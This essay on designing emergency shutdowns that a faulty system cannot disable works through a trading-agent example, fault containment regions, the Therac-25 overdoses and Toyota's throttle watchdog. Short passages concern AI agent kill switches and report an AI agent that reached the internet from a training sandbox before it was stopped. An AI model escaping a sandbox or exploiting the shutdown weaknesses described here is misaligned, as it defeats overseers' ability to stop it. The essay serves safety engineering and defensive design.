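# Keeping an Emergency Shutdown Independent of the System It Stops

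## What it means to keep a shutdown path separate

When a machine or program starts to do harm, an emergency shutdown brings it to a safe condition. A robot arm has a red button, a chemical plant has automatic valves that close when the pressure gets too high, and a program that trades shares has a "kill switch". Programmers often put the stop for a computer-controlled system inside the program that controls it, because that is the easiest place to write it. Such a stop passes every test in which the rest of the program works, but it is least reliable when the program has broken, which is when somebody needs it.

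Most automated agents repeat a cycle of reading inputs, deciding what to do, and acting. The code that runs this cycle is the *strategy loop*. The *shutdown path* is everything needed to stop the agent, from detecting trouble to carrying out the stop. The path is separate to the extent that a fault in the loop cannot disable it.

Industrial practice includes this separation in the definition of a safety device. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines a limiting device for robots as one that stops all motion "and is independent of the control program and the application programs". Microsoft, in *Robot Safety Basics*, requires an independent emergency stop on every robot system. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on kill switches for AI agents, starts from the same industrial idea, that the ability to halt a running process belongs to the environment around it, not to the process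 itself.

### Detect, decide, act

In its glossary entry for *safety instrumented system*, the US standards agency NIST describes an emergency shutdown system as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that together take a process to a safe state when it violates preset conditions. In a plant, these might be a pressure gauge that detects the problem, a small computer that compares the reading with a limit and triggers the stop, and a valve that carries it out. *Safety Systems*, from the engineering association IEEE, places the whole assembly in its own layer, separate from the ordinary process control.

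Detection, decision and action can each depend on the strategy loop. Detection depends on it when the shutdown uses a figure computed by the loop as its sensor. The decision depends on it when the comparison runs inside the loop's program, or when the result is stored in memory the loop can write to. The action depends on it when the loop has to carry out its own stop. One such dependency is enough to make the shutdown fail, however good the other two parts are.

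The jobs also take time, and harm can continue until the last one is done. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

### Five bugs in a trading agent

Take a small agent that trades the shares of one company. Its strategy loop might look like this:

```
halted = false
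position = 0

repeat:
    if halted, return
    try:
        prices = fetch_prices()
        order = choose_order(prices, position)
        send(order)
        position = position + order
        if loss(position, prices) > limit, raise StopTrading
    on any error:
        log it and carry on
```

Two things should stop the trading loop. An operator's button sets `halted` to true through a listener in the same program. A loss beyond the limit raises StopTrading, an error signal that should travel out of the loop to a shutdown routine, which sets the flag and cancels any open orders. Five ordinary bugs, easy to miss on a quick reading, can prevent these mechanisms from ending the trading within a single pass of the loop.

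Suppose `fetch_prices` connects to a server that accepts the connection but then sends nothing, and the programmer set no time limit. The operator presses the button and the flag turns true, but the loop doesn't stop because it is still waiting for prices and hasn't returned to the check. Orders already resting at the broker can still fill. If the server eventually responds, the loop resumes and sends one more order before it reads the flag.

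The error handler at the bottom is another problem. A programmer reasonably added it so that a dropped connection would not bring the agent down, but StopTrading is also an error, so the handler catches it before it can leave the loop. The handler then logs it and starts the next pass. The shutdown routine never runs, and the agent keeps trading while its log fills with notices of the broken limit.

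Other code can undo a stop without any error. Suppose a helper function copies the agent's settings, including `halted`, at the start of each pass and writes them all back at the end. If an operator presses the button mid-pass, the flag becomes true, but a few milliseconds later the helper restores the old value, false. The flag is *shared state*, meaning memory, files, flags or data that both the strategy loop and the shutdown path depend on. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, the embedded-software engineer Koopman (2014) warns against global variables because any part of a program can read or write them. He adds that a wild pointer, which causes a write to the wrong memory address, can corrupt a seemingly unrelated function. Faulty code can therefore change `halted` without mentioning it.

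The loss limit's failure is harder to notice. Suppose the agent sends an order for 1,000 shares. The broker fills it, but the confirmation is lost, so `send` ends in an error and the next line, which updates the position, never runs. The agent then sends the order again. If the first four confirmations are lost and the fifth arrives, the agent's record shows 1,000 shares, but the account holds 5,000. If the price then falls by $3, the limit check runs as written but uses the wrong position, so it computes a loss of $3,000 against a limit of $10,000, when the real loss is $15,000.

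Finally, a process manager can undo a successful stop. Many servers run this kind of tool, which restarts any program that exits. When the operator presses the button, the loop reads the flag and returns, and the program ends. The process manager then starts the program again from the top, where the first line sets `halted` to false. The second line sets the position to zero, whatever the account holds, so the restart also brings back the wrong position record. The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses the same hazard in machinery by requiring an emergency stop to hold until someone specifically overrides it. Releasing the device must only permit a restart, not cause one.

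### Moving the pieces out

The wrong position record breaks detection. The error handler, the overwritten flag and the restart each lose a decision that the program or the operator had already made, and the hung call blocks the action. A second program, here called the guard, can take over these jobs piece by piece. The moves to the guard are cumulative, and the table shows which bugs still defeat the stop after each one.

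| Bug | All inside the agent | Own process | Own data source | Own credentials | Own means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call that never returns | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | harmless |
| Handler that swallows the stop | defeats it | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Overwritten flag | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | harmless |
| Wrong position record | defeats it | defeats it | harmless | harmless | harmless |
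| Restart that resets the flag | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | defeats it | harmless |

**Own process.** The guard first gets its own process, with memory that the agent cannot write. It still reads the position that the agent publishes, and it still stops the agent by sending a message that sets `halted`. This fixes the swallowed stop, because the guard's loss check does not run inside the agent's error handler, but it fixes no other failure. The guard may well detect the hung call. If the agent sends a *heartbeat*, a signal at regular intervals to show that it is running, the guard can serve as a *watchdog*, a separate timer or processor that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. But the guard can respond only by setting a flag that the hung loop is not reading. It can also keep resending its message after an overwrite or a restart, but an agent whose flag has been cleared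 can still trade until the next message arrives.

Recent work on AI agents has taken this first step. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial settings, cites several runtime guards in support of separating the generator from the trusted decision mechanism. The trading example suggests that this separation achieves little if the guard still relies on the agent's figures and cannot stop the agent without its cooperation.

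**Own data source.** Next, the guard gets the account's holdings from the broker instead of the agent's position record, and takes prices from a second supplier. It now computes the $15,000 loss correctly. Koopman says that any two processors that check each other need independent observations of the inputs for full protection, because a checker that relies on the other processor's data is unprotected when those data are bad.

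**Separate credentials.** If the guard shares the agent's broker login, an agent stuck in a retry loop can use up the requests the broker allows per login, and the broker then refuses the guard's requests for account data. Separate logins prevent this. They can also carry different permissions, so that the guard can cancel orders and block the agent, but the agent cannot lift the block. Giving the guard its own login fixes none of the five bugs, so a team working through a list of known faults might skip it.

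**Own means of acting.** With those rights, the guard no longer needs the flag. It instructs the broker to cancel the open orders and refuse new ones from the agent's login. If the hung loop resumes and sends its late order, the broker rejects it. The helper function can still overwrite `halted`, but this doesn't lift the block. If the process manager restarts the agent in its trading state, the agent's orders still fail, provided the block stays in force at the broker until a person removes it.

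In a simpler version, the guard kills the agent's process through the operating system. This works despite a hung call or an overwritten flag, because the agent doesn't have to finish the call or read the flag. It still doesn't solve the restart problem, and it leaves resting orders live in the market unless something on the other side removes them, such as the timers some exchanges run. Stops that all count as the guard's "own means of acting" can therefore differ greatly in strength, and a useful way to compare them is by what still has to work for each to take effect.

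### Why a region cannot police itself

The guard and the agent may still share a computer, power supply and network connection. Engineers use the concept of a *fault containment region* to decide whether that matters. *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems* (Harper, Alger and Lala, 1991) defines it as a collection of components that works correctly whatever logical or electrical fault occurs outside it, and whose own faults cannot make hardware outside it fail. Koopman compares the region's boundary to a firewall. One fault inside the region may corrupt anything else in it.

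In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2004), Kopetz, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Vienna, defines a region as a set of subsystems sharing one or more resources that a single fault can affect. The designer assumes that each region fails independently of the others. This definition is more useful for inspecting a design, because the inspector can look for shared resources. Kopetz warns about several, including common hardware, the power supply, the oscillator, the earthing and a single timing source. He therefore counts a whole chip as one region in safety-critical work and rejects the assumption that an error detector on the same silicon can be independent.

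A region therefore cannot reliably check itself, because a fault that can corrupt anything inside the boundary can also corrupt the check. In the trading agent, a bad write to memory could damage the position, the limit, the flag, or the code that compares them, and nothing in the program guarantees that it will affect only what the check covers. Koopman observes that consistency checks assume at least some of the data is accurate. That assumption usually holds, so self-checks catch many faults and are worth having. But a shutdown that works only when the damage misses it is a weak last line of defence, so Kopetz places the error detector in a different region from the unit it monitors.

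More than a decade of fault-injection experiments, in which researchers cause faults on purpose and record what happens, provides evidence for this. Kopetz compares failures in which a faulty component falls silent, which the rest of the system can handle, with disruptive failures, in which it keeps transmitting at the wrong times. With no error detector, the ratio of silent to disruptive failures was about 50 to 1. With a local guardian, a checking device placed at the component, it was about 1,000 to 1. With an autonomous guardian at the centre of the network, the experimenters had seen no disruptive failures by 2004, though that does not prove none can occur. The comparison is rough because these are orders of magnitude from separate projects. The figures also cover only timing, not messages that arrive on schedule with the wrong number. Still, the local guardian cut disruptive failures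 by a factor of about twenty without eliminating them, which is roughly what one would expect of a guard that shares part of its surroundings with the component it guards.

The disruptive failures matter for an emergency stop because they can block a stop command sent over a shared communication channel. According to *Time triggered architecture*, earlier experiments had already shown that systems with such a channel need an independent guardian against the "babbling idiot", a component that transmits out of turn and crowds out the others. In the trading agent, a runaway retry loop can similarly saturate the network link that the guard uses to reach the broker.

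Whether two programs form one region or two depends on the fault. Two processes on the same machine are separate regions for a stray memory write, because the operating system keeps their memory apart, but they are a single region for a dead power supply, a full disk or a cut cable. Running one of them on a second machine in another building protects against those shared faults, although both programs still need the broker. The two nearly always share something, so a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables both the guarded system and its guard, remains possible.

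### The state to stop in

A trading agent that stops sending orders while it holds 5,000 falling shares is still losing money. The shutdown path is meant to bring the system to a *safe state*, which may be power off, a controlled halt or a simpler mode of operation. The European Union's regulation requires an emergency stop device to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", but stopping faster can create such risks.

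Machine builders handle the conflict with numbered stop categories. The Universal Robots *Glossary* says that in a Category 0 stop, the robot loses power immediately, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a Category 1 stop, the robot keeps power until it has come to rest along the path. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. For the trading agent, a Category 0 stop would block its login at once and leave its shares unsold. A Category 1 stop would cancel the open orders, sell the position in an orderly way, and then block the login.

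A controlled stop is often better than an immediate power cut, but it needs working machinery, which may be the same machinery that has just failed. Universal Robots cuts power immediately when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault, which is when there is least reason to trust the controller to stop the arm in an orderly way. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article in Control Design on the US standard NFPA 79, puts the emergency stop in Category 1. A designer can also combine the two by allowing a fixed number of seconds for an orderly stop and then cutting power. In the trading case, the orderly stop would have to run in the guard, since an agent with a wrong position record would sell 1,000 shares and report that it had finished.

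A *fail-safe* design does not need anyone or anything to issue a stop, because loss of power, of the signal or of the controller itself leads to the safe state. OSHA describes a three-position enabling device for people who work close to a robot. The robot can move only while the worker holds the device in the middle position, so either letting go or clenching stops it. The European Union similarly requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

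If the guard has to send a command to stop the agent, a guard that has crashed can't stop it, and perhaps nobody will notice until the agent needs to be stopped. The designer can instead have the broker accept the agent's orders only while the guard keeps renewing the agent's permission, for example every ten seconds. If the guard crashes, the renewals stop and the agent loses access. This causes a *spurious trip*, a shutdown when nothing dangerous is happening, whenever the guard crashes or the network drops a few renewals. A longer interval causes fewer spurious trips but gives a faulty agent more time to trade unsupervised. The guard must send each renewal only after completing its loss check, because a separate timer in its program would keep sending renewals after the check had hung.

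In his textbook *Real-Time Systems*, Kopetz treats being fail-safe as a property of the system under control, not of the computer controlling it. A railway can easily reach a safe state, because setting every signal to red stops the trains. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and cutting power to its flight controls would cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Kopetz calls such systems *fail-operational*, because they must continue to provide a minimum level of service after a failure. Their shutdown path cannot simply cut the power. It must transfer control from the faulty part to another that can provide that service and lies outside the region that failed.

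## The Therac-25 radiation machine: safety checks inside the control software

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose control program did much of the safety checking that hardware had done on earlier models. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, released the commercial version in late 1982, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients.

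No government body held a formal inquiry. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. AECL treated the program as proprietary, so the paper's description of the code relies heavily on what the company told the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

### One program to move the turntable and check it

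A medical linear accelerator fires a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. The electrons treat shallow tissue. To reach deeper tissue, the machine aims the beam at a target that turns it into X-rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment for each into the beam.

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam's path | Beam |
|---|---|---|
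| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam by scanning it; a chamber that measures the dose | 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV), low current |
| X-ray | Target, flattening filter, and another dose chamber | 25 MeV, about 100 times the current |
| Field light | A mirror and a lamp for positioning the patient; no dose chamber | None expected |

X-ray treatment needs the large current because the flattening filter, a cone that evens out the beam, absorbs so much of it. If the machine produces that current with the filter out of place, the patient receives far too much radiation. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson calls this the basic hazard of machines with two modes.

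The Therac-25's computer turned the turntable and checked its position using three small switches. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks for that check, which kept the beam off unless the equipment was in place. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software. The machine kept some hardware protection, including emergency switches in the treatment room and a system that cut the power after a hardware fault. But a program choosing the wrong beam for the turntable's position was not a hardware fault, and a person could use an emergency switch only after noticing that something was wrong.

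A single programmer wrote the software over several years. It ran as a set of tasks that took turns on one processor and exchanged information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner explain that one task could change a variable after a second task had read it but before the second task had acted on it. This makes a *race condition* possible, an error that occurs only when tasks run in a certain order.

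AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion, apparently counting only hardware failures, and did not justify the figure.

### Six overdoses, three known causes

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 patients received much larger doses, but over small areas.

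| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; less than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and tissue death; minor disability | Unknown |
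| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Data-entry race |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Data-entry race |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications | Counter overflow |

Only the last three of the six overdoses have an established software cause, though it is reasonable to suspect software in all of them. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty position switch, but its engineers could not reproduce the failure. Leveson and Turner think software is the likelier explanation, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima in 1987. An FDA official thought so too.

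Operators were not a reliable last check because they depended on the machine's own readings. At Hamilton, the console showed "no dose" after each of five attempts to treat the patient. In the first Tyler accident, it showed 6 units delivered out of 202 because the intense beam had saturated the dose chambers, which made them read low. The console also classed the fault as a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear by pressing one key. Operators had learned to press it because the machine stopped often and usually harmlessly. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

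### Tyler: an edit within eight seconds

The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler meant to give an electron treatment but typed "x" for X-ray, a common slip because most of her patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor back up, changed the letter to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen. Inside the program, the following happened:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task marked data entry as complete. It had already written a code for the X-ray mode into a shared variable two bytes long.
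2. A setup routine read one of those bytes, loaded the beam settings for X-rays, and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator made her correction within those eight seconds, and the keyboard task updated the shared variable.
4. Another task read the variable's other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The setup routine should have noticed the edit while it waited for the magnets. It did look for edits, but only while a certain flag was set, and a delay routine cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The routine ran several times, once for each magnet, so the program missed any edit made after the first.
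6. The setup routine finished, found data entry marked as complete, and let the treatment proceed.

The turntable now matched the corrected prescription, but the beam settings still matched the original one. The screen showed the correction, and the program seems to have had no check comparing the turntable with the beam. The patient received an unscanned beam at high current.

The machine detected something wrong and shut the beam off, but too late. Its software waited for three consecutive high readings before it cut the high voltage, which took about 0.3 seconds. In later simulations of the March accident, the whole overdose took less than one second, so nobody could have prevented it by reaching for an emergency switch. The display then showed "Malfunction 54", a message that, according to Leveson, AECL had expected to use only during its own development. The intercom was broken that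 day and the video monitor was unplugged. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again while the patient was getting up to find help.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce Malfunction 54. The clinic put it back into service, and the second patient received his overdose four days later. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the sequence with the operator and found that the fault depended on editing speed. He had to practise before he could edit fast enough to cause it at will. Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault, because a tester who typed slowly would never trigger it.

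AECL's repair made the program clear the flag after setting all the magnets. AECL also added another shared variable to record whether the cursor had left the bottom line. These changes fixed the known sequence, but the program still depended on shared variables as much as before.

### Yakima: a counter that came round to zero

The 1987 overdose at Yakima came from the software's check on the turntable. Before each treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. On each pass it added one to a shared variable, Class3. A nonzero value meant the turntable's position still needed checking.

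A separate housekeeping task read Class3. If the value was zero, the task skipped the position check. Otherwise, it checked the position and recorded any error in a second shared variable, F$mal. Set-Up Test allowed the treatment to go ahead if F$mal contained no errors.

The program checked the position only when the variable Class3 was nonzero. To keep it nonzero, the programmer had the software add one to it on every pass. But Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to 0, so on every 256th pass the program treated the position as settled and skipped the check.

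On 17 January the operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to line up the patient. The "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, arrived just as Class3 reached zero. The machine fired at 25 MeV with the mirror in the beam's path and neither the target nor the scanning in use. The console showed no dose and then a pause, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. Leveson and Turner do not explain what had cleared the error that earlier passes should have recorded in F$mal.

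Suppose each press of "set" falls at random within the counter's cycle. The chance of hitting the zero is then 1 in 256 per press, and the chance of hitting it at least once in *n* presses is

1 − (255/256)^*n*

A tester who tries the command 20 times has about a 7.5% chance of encountering the fault. The chance rises to about 54% over 200 tries and 98% over 1,000. A fault like this can go undetected through a good deal of testing and still be likely to occur in a busy clinic.

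The risk per treatment was probably lower than 1 in 256. The Tyler clinic alone had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, and if every treatment on all eleven machines had carried that risk, there should have been many more than six overdoses. Presumably the dangerous sequence was uncommon, or something else also had to go wrong. The 1 in 256 figure applies only to each press made when this failure was possible, and no record exists of how many such presses there were.

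AECL's patch set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

In both Therac-25 faults, shared state let the program lose a safety check without any sign of a breakdown. The trading agent lost an operator's command in the same way when its flag was overwritten. The failure at issue in Toyota's electronic throttle was a task that stopped running, but both Therac-25 faults could occur with every task still running. A watchdog that only checked that the tasks were running would have missed both faults.

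### The Therac-20's blown fuses

AECL had built an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Like the Therac-25, it offered both electrons and X-rays and used a computer, but the companies had added the computer to an existing accelerator that could work without one. They kept the accelerator's mechanical interlocks and the independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. When AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control, it decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards.

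The Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's routines, apparently without AECL's quality assurance manager knowing. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, tried to find out whether the Therac-20 had the same bug. At first he could not reproduce it. But his centre used its Therac-20 for teaching, and he noticed that whenever a new class of students started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trips would then stop for months.

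New students make many mistakes at the console and correct them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses on the Therac-20, and he traced the problem to the same bug that caused the Tyler overdoses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and Leveson and Turner report no injuries from the fault on that machine.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 offer something close to a natural experiment. Both had the same software error, and people triggered it on both. The Therac-20 had independent hardware protection and blew a fuse, while the Therac-25 lacked that protection and killed two patients. Without the repeated blown fuses in Chicago, the Therac-20's clean record might only have meant that nobody had typed the sequence that triggered the error.

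The comparison with the Therac-20 is good evidence that hardware outside the program can stop a beam that the program has set up wrongly. It provides little evidence of how much safer the Therac-20 was overall, because the machines also differed in their accelerator design, maximum energy and much of their code. Borger's finding covers only the Tyler fault, and there is no evidence that the Therac-20 contained the Class3 error.

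Good hardware protection can also hide a software error, as the Chicago fuses show. They had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and to the staff these looked like spurious trips, but each blown fuse may have indicated a dangerous beam setting. Because the hardware made the error harmless, nobody had a pressing reason to look for it, and AECL carried related code into a machine that lacked the same protection.

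### Patches and circuits

AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents, in April 1986, was to tell clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a full plan of corrections. AECL revised the plan five times before it settled on the final version in July 1987. The main changes divide as follows:

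| Problem | Change to the software | Added hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Program misses an edit | Clear the flag later; track the cursor | None specific to this bug |
| Class3 rolls over to zero | Use a fixed nonzero value | None specific to this bug |
| Dangerous pulse of radiation | Shut down after one high reading instead of three | Separate circuit that stops the beam after one high pulse |
| Turntable out of place | Position interlock in the program | Position sensor (a potentiometer) and an interlock circuit |
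| Operator resumes after a dose fault | Suspend treatment and require all settings again | None |
| Machine parts move unexpectedly | None | Foot switch that the operator must hold down |

The first two software changes each remove one known error, while the single-pulse circuit responds to a dangerous pulse whatever caused it. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. AECL had planned it before the 1987 overdose but had not yet installed it at Yakima. An AECL quality assurance manager later said the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented that accident.

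If so, a circuit designed after one bug would have protected a patient from another that nobody had yet found. But the claim is open to doubt because the new circuit monitored signals from the dose chambers, and no dose chamber was in the beam when the turntable was in the field-light position, as it was at Yakima. The circuit might have had nothing to measure. Users later asked for a fixed chamber, independent of the turntable, and Yakima was installing one by the summer of 1987. AECL offered it to other clinics as an option.

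The separate sensor and interlock for the turntable address this gap, and AECL could have added them much earlier. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent position sensor in September 1985. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock that November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986. AECL instead improved the position switches and the software that read them, and announced that safety had risen by at least five orders of magnitude. The medical physicist at Yakima later cited that figure as one reason the staff had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

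By February 1987 the FDA had stopped relying on software repairs. The director of its Division of Radiological Products wrote that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced that it was free of other errors that could cause serious injury. The agency told AECL to add a hardware interlock for the turntable and to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment until the corrections were complete.

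A later safety review led to the same remedy for other parts of the machine. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection and found no path through it that would cause a failure. But the code was too complex and the time too short for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL agreed to fit interlocks that did not depend on the computer. That seems the right response when an inspection finds no faults in code that is hard to follow.

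### "Always another software bug"

*Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a review by the US government's audit office (GAO), lists the Therac-25 among recalls in the most serious class and gives the cause as two software defects. Leveson and Turner consider that kind of explanation misleading and even dangerous. It implies that removing the defects should have made the machine safe. AECL acted on that assumption more than once, and further overdoses followed.

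Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, expect any complex program to misbehave under some conditions, and write that "there is always another software bug". They argue that designers must therefore ensure that no single software error can injure a patient. They also blame the management of AECL, the manufacturer. In June 1985 the physicist at the Marietta clinic asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without scanning it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not, and the company did not investigate. The following spring its staff told the Tyler clinic that they knew of no other overdoses, although they had already dealt with the one at Hamilton. An independent interlock would have reduced the harm from these management failures without correcting them.

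Leveson (2017) returned to the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25* and found that designers still often replaced hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Software often controlled the backups that remained. She based this on expert judgement from decades of accident investigations and did not survey the field, so her finding does not measure how common the practice is. She also reports that before every software-related accident she had studied, a probabilistic risk assessment had persuaded decision makers that it could not happen.

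Her review also limits how widely the lessons from the Therac-25 apply, because coding errors like the two described here rarely cause accidents. Nearly all software-related accidents, she writes, come from flawed requirements, in which the program does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong. An independent interlock can also help when the requirements are flawed, but only if its designers have recognised the danger. The Therac-25's danger was easy to recognise because the industry had known for years what happens when the turntable is in the wrong place.

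## Toyota's electronic throttle: what a watchdog can and cannot see

The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle is about one part of a program stopping while the rest keeps running. A watchdog should detect this, and the 2005 Toyota Camry had one. But in 2013 a jury heard evidence that the Camry's watchdog could not detect when the most important piece of software in the throttle controller had stopped.

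The case grew out of complaints about *unintended acceleration*, in which a car speeds up without the driver meaning it to. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) counts 9,698 such reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, between 2000 and 2010, of which 3,054 involved Toyota vehicles. Two recalls covered nearly eight million Toyota vehicles whose accelerator pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat, but neither included the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers looked for an electronic cause and could not prove one, while an Oklahoma jury decided that defects in the throttle system had caused a death.

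### From the pedal to the throttle

The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. Drivers used to move it through a mechanical linkage from the accelerator pedal. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the linkage on the Camry with electronics. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how far the valve should open, and a motor moves it there.

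A driver can usually overcome an open throttle by braking, and NASA found no electrical way for the throttle system to disable the brakes. But pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that assists them. In government tests that Koopman cites, holding the car then took an average of about 175 pounds of force on the pedal, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with the vacuum intact.

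The engine computer contains two processors. The main processor runs the engine with a program of more than 280,000 lines. The second, the monitor chip, receives the sensor signals, passes them to the main processor, and monitors its operation.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, spent about 18 months with his team examining Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. The slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, divide the main processor's work into 24 tasks, all of which should always be active. The operating system keeps one bit of memory for each task to record whether to run it. If a fault flips that bit, the operating system stops running the task but keeps running the others, a failure engineers call *task death*.

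Barr's slides refer to the most important of the 24 as "Task X". In normal driving it works with a second task as follows:

1. About every 8 milliseconds, Task X reads the pedal position and other inputs and computes a throttle angle.
2. Task X writes the angle into a global variable.
3. The motor control task reads the variable and drives the throttle motor to that angle.

If Task X dies, nothing updates the variable, but the motor control task keeps using its last value. A throttle that was 20% open stays 20% open, whatever the driver does with the accelerator. Task X also determines when a car under cruise control has reached its set speed, so if it dies while the car is accelerating, the car can keep accelerating.

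Task death also makes other memory errors more dangerous. If a stray write changes the throttle variable, Task X normally overwrites the wrong value within milliseconds, but if the task has died, the wrong value stays. Toyota's engineers protected many important variables by *mirroring*, storing a second copy and comparing the two whenever the program reads the value. Barr found that they had mirrored neither the throttle variable nor the operating system's record of live tasks.

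### Five fail-safes in one task

NASA describes five fail-safe modes. Three are "limp home" modes, which restrict the throttle when a pedal sensor seems faulty. The fourth cuts fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute when the driver has released the pedal, and the fifth shuts the engine off. The fuel cut seems an especially strong safeguard because it limits engine speed however far the throttle is open.

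Barr found that all five fail-safes ran inside Task X, so if that task died, the throttle would freeze and the defences against a frozen throttle would be lost. The fuel cut used different machinery from the throttle but depended on the same software. The throttle control and its fail-safes therefore shared a fault containment region.

Two defences lay outside Task X. The first was the main processor's watchdog, which restarts the processor unless software resets its timer often enough. A restart would have revived a dead task, because it clears the memory and starts every task afresh. But according to Barr, the code that reset the watchdog's timer ran in a *timer interrupt*, a short routine that a hardware clock makes the processor run at fixed intervals. The interrupt runs whether or not the tasks do, so it kept resetting the watchdog while Task X was dead.

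NASA gives a different account, in which the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog. The difference matters when the processor is overloaded, because the overload would keep that task from running and trigger a restart, whereas an interrupt would still run. It matters much less when a task dies. As Koopman points out, a dead task reduces the load on the processor, so the lowest-priority task would have had more time to reset the watchdog.

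The second defence, the monitor chip, could shut off the throttle motor independently. The motor ran only while both processors enabled it, and if either disabled it, springs returned the valve to a nearly closed position. But the chip could not independently detect this fault because it did not calculate how far the throttle should be open. Its "system guards" could check whether the throttle was following its command, and after Task X died the throttle would follow an outdated command perfectly.

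The chip had one check that could detect that Task X had died. The main processor sent the state of the brake pedal back to the chip, which compared it with its own reading. With Task X dead, the message would stop changing, so the two readings would disagree when the driver next pressed the brake. The chip would close the throttle about 0.2 seconds later and stall the engine about three seconds after that.

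This "brake echo check" worked only if the brake pedal changed state. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the two readings agreed until the driver's foot came completely off the pedal, which is unlikely in a runaway car. Barr also objected to the check's response, because restarting the computer would have restored control without stalling the car.

Koopman was also concerned that both pedal signals passed through the same input circuit on the chip before reaching the main processor, so one fault there could corrupt both. A Toyota witness said that the company did not receive the source code for the chip's software and held no design review of it. NASA did not get the code either, although Barr's team later did.

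### Killing the tasks one at a time

Barr's table of what happened when testers killed each task separately draws on vehicle tests by experts for both sides, along with analysis of the code. Grouped by response, the results are:

| Response to the death of one task | Number of tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog restarts the computer | 1 | The task that runs every millisecond |
| Another electronic check stalls the engine | 2 | Two tasks, one caught by a communication check and one by the immobiliser |
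| Engine stalls for mechanical reasons | 2 | Fuel injection and one task tied to engine rotation |
| A check acts only after the driver moves a pedal | 4 | Task X, motor control and two tasks that receive data |
| Not detected in at least one vehicle test | 15 | Eight spark tasks, three speed tasks and four others |

The table is good evidence against the watchdog, which caught one task death out of 24. It is weaker evidence of danger, because losing one of the eight spark tasks, which switch the ignition on and off in the four cylinders, would presumably make the engine run badly rather than race. A task is also labeled "not detected" if no check acted in at least one test, so a check may have acted in others. Task X is not among the 15 tasks with that label, because the brake echo check could catch its death.

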